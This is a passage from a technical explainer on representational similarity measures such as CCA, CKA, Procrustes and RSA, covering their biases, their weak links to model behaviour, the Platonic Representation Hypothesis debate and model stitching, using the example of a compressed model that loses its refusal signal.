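PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th combination that CCA found in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A combination gets more weight if it contributes more to the layer's activations. The weights for u and v are 10 and 1, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. The weights come from only one of the models, so swapping X and Y can change the result.

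The Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

distance = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Developers usually scale both matrices to length 1 first, so that the squared distance runs from 0 to 2. No rotation can turn w into v, and the squared distance in the example is 2/101, or 0.02.

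Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, starts from the relations between inputs instead of from directions. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the inner product of the original's activations for inputs i and j, and so measures how similar those two inputs are inside the original. CKA treats K and L as two long lists of numbers and takes their cosine similarity:

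CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

In the example, ‖XᵀY‖² is 100², or 10,000, and both factors in the denominator are √(100² + 1²). CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Losing v lowers CKA by only about 0.0001 because the variance along v is a hundredth of the variance along u, and CKA in effect squares variances.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances between inputs:

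RSA = the correlation or cosine similarity between D^X and D^Y, where D^Xᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

and xᵢ is now the row of activations for input i. RSA is closely related to CKA, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, point out. With squared distances, and after subtracting row and column averages from both matrices, the cosine similarity equals CKA, so it too is 0.9999 here. Many neuroscientists use a different distance, based on the correlation between two inputs' activations, and rotating the activations changes that version.

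Nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are close to each other. For each input i, the developer finds its k nearest neighbours in each model, N^X(i) and N^Y(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N^X(i) ∩ N^Y(i)| / k.

Suppose k = 10 and the requests' lengths are evenly spread. In the original, the ten nearest neighbours of a harmful request are all harmful requests of similar length. In the copy, the ten nearest neighbours of a question are all questions of similar length, whether harmful or not. Only about half of one model's neighbours also match on the other model's flag, and the overlap is slightly below 0.5. Chance alone would give an overlap of 10/999, or about 0.01.

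| Score | Result in the example | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 0.5 | Any affine map |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, and other affine maps only if the same directions stay above the threshold |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | Reordering, uniform scaling and shifts, plus any affine map of the model that doesn't supply the weights |
| Procrustes, squared distance | 0.02 out of 2 | Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts |
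| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts |
| RSA, centred squared distances | 0.9999 | Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Slightly below 0.5 | Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, plus any change in distances that keeps each input's neighbours in the same order |

### Why a small direction can matter

A developer who accepted any copy with a CKA above 0.99 would accept this one, although it has lost the information that the original relied on to refuse requests. A direction with low variance can still have a large influence, because the next layer multiplies each direction by a weight. With a weight of 100 on v and 1 on u, v would affect the next layer ten times as much as u.

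Raghu and colleagues had evidence for treating low-variance directions as mostly noise. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they restricted a layer of 512 units to the 25 most important directions that SVCCA found, and accuracy hardly changed. But losing a direction that matters only for rare inputs would also have little effect on accuracy across ten classes.

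CCA gave the most informative result in the example, but only before averaging. Its separate correlations, 1 and 0, show that the models share one direction and not the other, while their average, 0.5, could also mean that both correlations are 0.5. In a layer with thousands of units, however, one zero among the correlations would be easy to miss. Neighbour overlap also did well only because the example has so few units. When thousands of units contribute to each distance, losing one small direction rarely changes which inputs are nearest.

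The developer can do better by choosing inputs that isolate the property of interest. If all 1,000 requests had the same length, u would drop out. CKA would then compare only v and w, and would fall from 0.9999 to 0. For a real model, the developer could write harmful and harmless requests in pairs that match in length, topic and style.

### High scores from unrelated activations

Standard CKA can also be high when the two models have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared matrices of random numbers and found that CKA rose as they added columns. They quote an approximation for such matrices. When both have d units and n inputs, it reduces to

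CKA ≈ d/(d + n + 1).

Two matrices of pure noise would score about 0.91 with 5,000 units and 500 prompts, and 0.09 with the same number of units and 50,000 prompts. The activations of a real layer usually vary along fewer directions than the layer has units, which lowers the score expected by chance, but a developer can't assume that score is negligible.

The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are large and positive in both matrices even when the models are unrelated. As the number of units in a layer grows, the off-diagonal entries shrink relative to the diagonal, until both matrices look like the same diagonal matrix.

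The usual remedy is to set the diagonals to zero and adjust for the centring. Write K̃ and L̃ for the uncentred matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and rᵢ and sᵢ for the sums of their i-th rows. The corrected measure of agreement is

S(K, L) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ rᵢ)(Σ sᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA is S(K, L)/√(S(K, K) × S(L, L)). It is close to zero for unrelated activations, and can be slightly negative.

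Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity made while people looked at the same images. For recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, standard CKA was equally high whether the recordings were paired with the right images or shuffled at random, so the apparent similarity between networks and brains had nothing to do with the images. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases.

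Debiased CKA still has some bias. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. An unbiased estimator does exist for the squared distance between the two centred similarity matrices, which they call the centered kernel distance. The estimator's variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Unlike CKA, this distance also depends on the overall size of each model's activations.

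Recording only some of a layer's units causes the opposite error, making the usual debiased CKA too low, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If both representations have an effective dimension of γ, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance, and the developer records Q units from each, the score is multiplied by about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q). With γ = 100 and Q = 100, two perfectly matched representations would score about 0.5. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which is useful in neuroscience, where recording every unit is rarely possible. A developer who has the weights can record them all.

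### Outliers

A single unusual input can dominate CKA, because the score squares quantities that are already squared. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when someone copies a set of activations and moves some of them a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the set and its altered copy approaches

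(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average of ‖x‖²) × √γ.

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place and γ is again the effective dimension. Because CKA centres the points, moving one away from the rest has the same effect as moving all the others away from it. With 1,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.01. A CKA value this low would indicate almost no similarity, even though the two sets are identical for 999 of the inputs.

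Such a shift may have no effect on behaviour, because the next layer doesn't respond to it if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues showed a related case in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations for all the images of one class further away without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could label more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move.

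Outliers can raise CKA as well. If one input out of 1,000 produces activations 100 times as large as the rest in both models, it dominates both K and L, and CKA will be close to 1 even if the two models' activations for the other 999 inputs are unrelated. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high similarity between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

They also show how easily a developer could manipulate the score. They retrained a network to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA values between its layers toward a chosen pattern. The resulting charts resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. Accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% for the original network. In a similar experiment that raised CKA between all the layers, the retrained network had moved a group of images from one class far from the rest, although the training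 objective didn't call for outliers. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a supplier who promised a high CKA could train for it.

Before trusting a CKA score, the developer should check the length of each input's activations and recompute the score without the inputs whose activations are longest. Scaling every input's activations to the same length also limits the influence of outliers, but it discards any information in the length. Davari and colleagues recommend several measures, including the Procrustes distance, which doesn't square the variances.

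The Procrustes distance also suits a developer who updates a model repeatedly, because it obeys the triangle inequality. If two updates each move the activations by at most 0.1, the total distance is at most 0.2. CKA has no such simple bound. If each version has a CKA of 0.985 with the one before, the CKA between the first and third versions can be as low as 0.94, and after ten such updates the CKA with the first version could, in principle, be zero.

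### Irrelevant activity

A copy can also score badly because it contains more than the original. Suppose another copy keeps both of the original's directions and adds 99 new ones that its later layers ignore:

Y = [10u, v, 10z₁, …, 10z₉₉],

where the z columns are unrelated to u, to v and to one another. CKA between X and this Y is only 0.10. A developer with a cut-off of 0.9 would reject this copy, which still has the signal for harmful requests, and accept the earlier one, which had lost it.

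Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified this weakness while looking for networks that solve a task in a new way. They wanted to penalise a new network for resembling an old one. But if the penalty used CKA, the new network could keep the old solution and lower its score just by adding irrelevant activity. (They report that noise drives RSA toward zero as well. That is true when RSA is the correlation between the distance matrices. In the cosine version they analyse, RSA approaches the average distance divided by the root-mean-square distance, which is usually well above zero.)

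They used linear regression instead, because it has a direction. The share of X's variance that Y can predict is

R²(Y→X) = 1 − min ‖YM − X‖² / ‖X‖², over all matrices M.

For the copy with 99 extra directions, R²(Y→X) is 1 because the copy still contains everything in the original, but R²(X→Y) is only 0.01. A developer who wants to know whether the copy has lost anything should look at R²(Y→X), measured on inputs that weren't used to fit M.

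Regression has the same problem with low-variance directions. For the copy without v, R²(Y→X) is 100/101, or about 0.99, because v accounts for so little of the total variance. The developer has to compute R² separately for each direction that matters, which gives 1 for u and 0 for v.

### Choosing which layers to compare

A quantized copy has the same layers as its original, so the developer can compare each layer with its counterpart. When two models differ in depth, their layers don't match one to one, so researchers often compute a similarity score for every pair of layers across the two models and report the highest.

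The highest of many scores tends to be high even when all of them reflect chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 64-layer models have 4,096. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the 12-layer models and 3.6 for the 64-layer models. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect, but deeper models still tend to get a higher top score by chance.

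A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the layers before looking at the scores, for example by comparing layers at the same relative depth. This is also a better test of whether one model can replace another, because a probe reads one particular layer and a good match elsewhere in the network doesn't help it.

### Whether capable models converge

These faults are central to a dispute over whether AI models are becoming more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data and objectives, even networks for images and networks for text, converge toward a shared model of reality as they become more capable. As evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

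Larger models tend to have more units and more layers, and both can raise a similarity score by chance. A high score between two large models is therefore not enough to establish the strongest form of the hypothesis, which might lead a developer to expect any two capable models to be nearly interchangeable internally.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured the chance level directly and corrected for it:

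1. Compute the score for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one model is paired with a random input in the other, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find a threshold that few scores exceed, such as the 95th percentile.
4. Set the calibrated score to zero if the original score is below the threshold, and otherwise to (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold).

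If the raw CKA is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.92, the calibrated score is (0.95 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92), or 0.375. When the raw score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the highest over all pairs, so that the correction accounts for the search over layer pairs as well as the number of units.

After this correction, the rise in CKA and similar measures with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. This makes sense because CKA's chance level grows with the number of units, while neighbour overlap's is k/(n − 1) for any model. Gröger and colleagues found that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only in these local neighbourhoods.

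*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration.

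You et al. then counted a shared link or neighbour fully only if its relative length was the same in both models. At their loosest setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other still counted for half, while at a stricter setting a 1% mismatch reduced its weight to 0.37. As they made this condition stricter, agreement weakened both locally and globally. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

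In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both revisions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that 88% of the tree links that two models shared were links between an input and its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure was mostly repeating the local one.

Shi and colleagues object mainly to how Gröger and colleagues search over layers. Gröger and colleagues set the threshold from the highest score over all pairs of layers in the shuffled data, and this score grows with the layers' effective dimension. A layer that scores high by chance can therefore set the threshold for the whole model, even if the real agreement is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the highest CKA changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the language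 model, the trend kept its original sign.

LLaMA-1 comes in only four sizes, so a trend within it is weak evidence either way. Shi and colleagues claim only that global convergence remains an open question. They also note that the original hypothesis is stronger than its evidence can support. In its ideal form, it implies that all distances between inputs match across models, but the evidence was neighbour overlap, which can be high even when two models differ on every distance.

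Even neighbour overlap depends on the number of neighbours compared, k, and the size of the test set. Shi and colleagues discuss a study in which the overlap collapsed on larger test sets when k was held constant. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 100,000 inputs than among 1,000, so the models must agree on finer distinctions to produce the same overlap. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

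### What to compare a score with

The dispute is about whether different models are more alike than chance, but a replacement model has to meet a much higher standard. Almost any compressed copy would easily beat the shuffled baseline. Even the copy that lost its signal for harmful requests would beat it, because its calibrated CKA would still be close to 1.

Shuffling also doesn't remove similarity that is unrelated to training. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in any network, even one with random weights. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with those of an untrained network and those of a network trained on random labels. CKA was high in both comparisons, although the networks had very different filters and their activations weren't equally useful for classification.

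A developer therefore needs reference scores from real models, computed with the same inputs, layers and similarity measure. An untrained network of the same design, compared with the original, gives a low score. Two runs of the original give the highest score the copy could reach, and a separately trained model with the same benchmark accuracy shows how much similarity to expect from equal accuracy alone. If the copy scores no higher than that separately trained model, the developer has no reason to expect old probes to work on it. A score near the top of the range is more encouraging, but it is evidence about the copy's behaviour only to the extent that the measure tracks behaviour.

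## Checking whether similarity scores track behaviour

To test whether a high similarity score predicts similar behaviour, researchers need models whose differences they already know. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to get them. Researchers can run both models on the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ. Or they can train groups of models to differ, for example by using correct labels for one group and scrambled labels for another, and check whether the score is higher for models in the same group than for models in different groups.

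Each approach has a weakness. Two models' outputs may differ because of the final classifier, even if the representations beneath it match. And models that researchers trained to differ may not have learned what the researchers intended.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity scores by sensitivity and specificity, which are also used to judge medical tests. A score is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect behaviour, and specific if it doesn't respond to changes that leave behaviour unchanged.

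To test specificity, they compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Such models give similar predictions on ordinary data, so a specific score should put layer 7 of one model close to layer 7 of the other. PWCCA put these two layers further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, putting them closer together than layer 7 and layer 4 or 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance put them closer together than two layers of the same model only when those layers were four or five apart.

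To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those of least variance. They counted the damage as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different seeds. To measure how much information was lost, they used a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It was 80% accurate on the intact last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

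| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, only about 23 of the layer's 768 components remained, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The specificity test counts any response to the seed as a false alarm. But the seed can change how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests. They took the model or layer that did best on some task as a reference, and measured how far every other one was from it in both representation and accuracy. They then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

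| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
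| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image models | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes had the highest average on the language tests (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA), but the differences between rows matter more than those between columns. In the first two rows, the layers differ so much that probes work well on some and hardly at all on others. The other rows are closer to the developer's problem because they compare whole models that differ only in their seeds.

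The 100 models in the third row were about equally accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another in ordinary sentence pairs. On pairs such as "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge", their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. It is encouraging that the similarity scores partly tracked these differences, even though they used activations from ordinary sentences only.

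Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which makes a correlation of 0.55 easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order. Given two of these fine-tuned models, Procrustes would correctly pick the one whose accuracy is further from the reference's about 70% of the time. The figures for the last three rows are 59%, 52% and 53%, while guessing would give 50%.

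### Twenty-four measures on six tests

*ReSi* is a much larger comparison, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests ask whether a measure

- tracks differences in accuracy;
- tracks differences in individual outputs;
- separates models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones;
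- separates models that rely on a shortcut from models that don't;
- separates models trained with different amounts of artificially altered data;
- rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

The first two tests use ten models that differ only in their seeds, which makes 45 pairs. For the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial hint to the training data that gave away the correct label, and varied how often the hint was right. A result of 1 means that every pair trained with equally reliable hints scored higher than every other pair. Chance would give at most about 0.3. These are the results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, a small image classifier:

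| Measure | Accuracy difference, BERT | Accuracy difference, ResNet18 | Output difference, BERT | Output difference, ResNet18 | Shortcut, BERT | Shortcut, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
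| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Most of these measures track differences in individual outputs better than differences in accuracy. This is expected, because models with equal accuracy can still give different outputs on many inputs. For BERT, PWCCA is misleading because it rates models as more alike when their outputs differ more.

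The shortcut results matter most for safety. Half of the 24 measures perfectly separated ResNet18 models that had learned to trust the hint to different degrees. For BERT, no measure scored above 0.64, so a developer couldn't have relied on any of them to tell whether a retrained BERT had picked up a shortcut.

No measure was best for language, images and graphs alike. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while neighbour overlap ranked first for images. Results also varied between networks on the same film reviews, where CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was −0.06 for BERT but 0.48 for SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights.

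Newer measures improve on some of these results. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines several layers of each network before comparing them. For output differences in SmolLM2, its version of CKA reached a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.52 for ordinary CKA. On Ding and colleagues' hardest language tests, it reached 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, where the best older scores were 0.24 and 0.12. (The paper's table appears to swap the labels of its two kinds of correlation. These are the rank correlations that match the table above.) But for accuracy differences in ResNet18 it reached only 0.17, less than half of ordinary CKA's result. Khandait and Gerken also found that combining layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy, while combining the deepest layers worked best for outputs, so a developer would have to choose the layers before knowing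 how the models differ.

### Large differences are easier to track

The strongest correlations with behaviour come from a study of image models. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 networks on 20 datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, usually from its second-to-last layer. They then compared the classifiers' decisions, including which images each got right and which classes it confused. Across pairs of networks, they correlated this behavioural similarity with each representational score:

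| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity is a regression score, similar to the R² that Qian and Pehlevan used. Many neuroscientists use it to compare networks with brains. Bo and colleagues attribute its weak result to regression being so flexible that it can predict even an untrained network's activations from those of a trained one.

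A correlation of 0.70 looks much better than any of the *ReSi* results above for models that differ only in their seeds, but Bo and colleagues' collection included untrained versions of four networks. Untrained networks differ greatly from trained ones in activations and behaviour, so a score could correlate with behaviour just by separating trained networks from untrained ones. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested coarse distinctions and didn't fully explore finer ones, such as differences in initialisation. A compressed copy usually differs from its original far less than models trained from different seeds differ from each other, so their result provides little evidence on whether the scores can rank such copies.

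A similarity score can also distinguish models for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, so separating families of models well doesn't show that it tracks what they do. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well scores separate families using d′, the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores, divided by their spread. RSA did best with 3.95, and linear predictivity did worst with 2.02. But when Bo and colleagues used behaviour to separate convolutional networks from transformers, even the best behavioural measure had an average d′ of only 0.61.

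### Equal scores from differently organised networks

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a network divides its work among units and checked whether the scores would show it. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training objective pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. They trained 20 networks of each kind and compared both kinds with ordinary networks:

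| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units group together | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

A specialised network was as similar to an ordinary one as two ordinary networks were to each other, according to the three standard scores. Yet the specialised networks used more separate sets of units for different digits. A measure that compares units by the inputs they respond to (fourth row) detected this difference easily.

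The experiment is good evidence that the standard scores can miss a change in internal organisation, but only modest evidence that they miss a change in behaviour. The gap on blurred digits is 3.6 points, and it was statistically significant only when Bertram and colleagues pooled the three heaviest levels of blur. The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on clear digits (98.3% against 98.6%).

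The scores' insensitivity also results directly from their design. All three ignore rotations, and a rotation can spread one specialised unit's activity over many units. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants to keep. A probe retrained on the new network would probably work either way, but an explanation that names particular units would not carry over.

Low scores can mislead too. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have low CKA with one another but still produced very similar outputs.

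### Higher similarity where answers differ

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Average CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). If CKA tracked behaviour, the reverse should be true. CKA was also higher on problems that few of the models solved (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where it was 0.76 for the hard problems and 0.89 for the easy ones.

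Part of the first gap may be an artefact, because ordinary CKA rises when there are fewer inputs, and the sets of problems with equal and different answers may differ in size. This can't explain the gap between hard and easy problems, because those sets were nearly the same size (201 and 224 problems). *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the same pattern for image classifiers on ImageNet, where global similarity measures were higher for images on which the models disagreed.

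Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt, which makes their activations more alike. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use CKA on a group of prompts to estimate how often two models agree on them.

The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of similarity score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, an entry to a 2026 competition on comparing representations, argues that CKA computed over many categories mostly measures whether both networks can tell the categories apart, which any competent classifier can do. Using only pictures of dogs removed that shared signal and exposed disagreements between network designs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that three measures ranked 27 representations similarly, but that changing the set of inputs shifted the effect under study by more than the size of the effect itself.

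### What an average over tasks leaves out

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed mathematically what these scores measure. They define a task as a list z with one target number for each input, for example marking whether a request is harmful. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to approximate z. If the fit penalises large weights, the best readout from X gives outputs proportional to Kz, and the best readout from Y gives outputs proportional to Lz, where K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ as before. Multiplying the two lists of outputs entry by entry and summing gives their agreement on the task, zᵀKLz.

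Now let z be random, with targets that have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs. Writing E for the average over such tasks,

CKA = E[zᵀKLz] / √(E[zᵀK²z] × E[zᵀL²z]).

CKA is therefore the average agreement between the two models' best readouts, scaled so that identical models score 1. The average squared correlation from CCA has the same form, but the penalty applies to the size of the readout's outputs instead of the size of its weights.

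A developer can learn almost nothing from the average about the task they care about, as in the earlier example where a copy loses the signal for harmful requests. The original's activations are X = [10u, v] and the copy's are Y = [10u, w], where u encodes a request's length, v whether it is harmful and w whether it is a question. If the task is to read off length, the agreement is 100 × 100, or 10,000. If the task is to detect harmful requests, the agreement is zero, because the copy's activations do not encode v. Every other task unrelated to length also contributes zero. CKA is still 10,000/10,001, because detecting harmful requests adds only 1 to the original's total of 10,001.

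A rare property has even less influence on the average, because it adds little variance to the activations. The random tasks also differ from real ones in that they give unrelated targets to two paraphrases of the same request, whereas a useful harm detector must give both the same target.

Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the lowest agreement on any task. With centred activations, this score can never exceed zero, because neither layer can decode a target that is the same for every input. They also suggest choosing fixed tasks, which is more practical. The developer could set z to the harm labels and compute the agreement for that task alone, or train a probe on each model and compare the probes' predictions on new requests.

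Their results also help explain why Procrustes detected deleted components sooner than CKA. With suitable scaling, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse doesn't always hold, because many small differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while hardly affecting the average. The guarantee applies only to the average, so readouts for a particular task could still differ more.

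Decoding a property from a layer also does not show that the model uses it. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

### Uses that survive the evidence

Defenders of similarity scores can accept most of these results. Ding and colleagues argue that a small set of behavioural tests can miss differences between models, whereas a score based on activations doesn't depend on choosing behaviours in advance. It can therefore point to differences nobody has thought to test. Bo and colleagues add that networks can compute the same function in different ways, so a score isn't wrong just because it departs from behaviour. Bertram and colleagues say their results limit the conclusions the scores can support but don't invalidate the scores.

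This is a good defence of the scores as exploratory tools. A score that helps a developer decide where to look can be wrong fairly often and still save work. But the defence doesn't justify accepting a copy on the basis of a CKA above 0.95, since that means deciding not to look further.

Similarity scores can also predict tendencies across many models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 language models play eight games in 276 pairings, including each model with itself. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better. In a game where one model guesses the other's secret word from a hint, the predicted number of correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair. Similar pairs also produced less novel writing. Both effects remained after Potter and colleagues accounted for model size and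 differences in performance. This result could help someone assemble a team of models, but it is a trend over hundreds of pairs and doesn't show how any one pair will behave.

For a replacement model, the scores are most useful for finding the layers that changed most and for deciding which of several copies to test first. Before using a score to decide which copy to test first, the developer should check it as Ding and colleagues did. With 20 compressed copies of one original, the developer could measure each copy's change in refusal rate and its distance from the original, then correlate the two. With so few copies, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. A higher one would support using the score to order further copies of the same model for refusal tests, but not for tests of other behaviours. Even if the correlation matched Procrustes' result on misleading word overlap,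 the score would put about three in ten pairs of copies in the wrong order, so the copy closest to the original would still need its own refusal test.

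## Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another

Model stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's activations, whereas similarity scores only compare the two sets. A developer runs an input through the early layers of one model, feeds the result into the late layers of another, and checks whether the combination still works.

### The procedure

The model that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. The test has five steps:

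1. Freeze both models, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut each model at a chosen layer.
3. Put a small connector s between the two parts. It is usually an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift).
4. Train only the connector.
5. Measure the joined model's accuracy on new inputs, and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy.

If E stands for the sender's early layers and L for the receiver's late layers, the joined model computes L(s(E(x))) for an input x. The stitching penalty is the receiver's accuracy minus the joined model's accuracy. If the receiver scores 90% and the joined model 87%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

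The method comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). The late layers came from AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without a connector, the joined models were wrong more than 99% of the time, since separately trained networks use different coordinates. With a connector, replacing AlexNet's first convolutional layer with another network's did not raise the error. Replacing all five convolutional layers raised it to 50% if the other network was also trained on ImageNet, and to 65% if it was trained on pictures of places.

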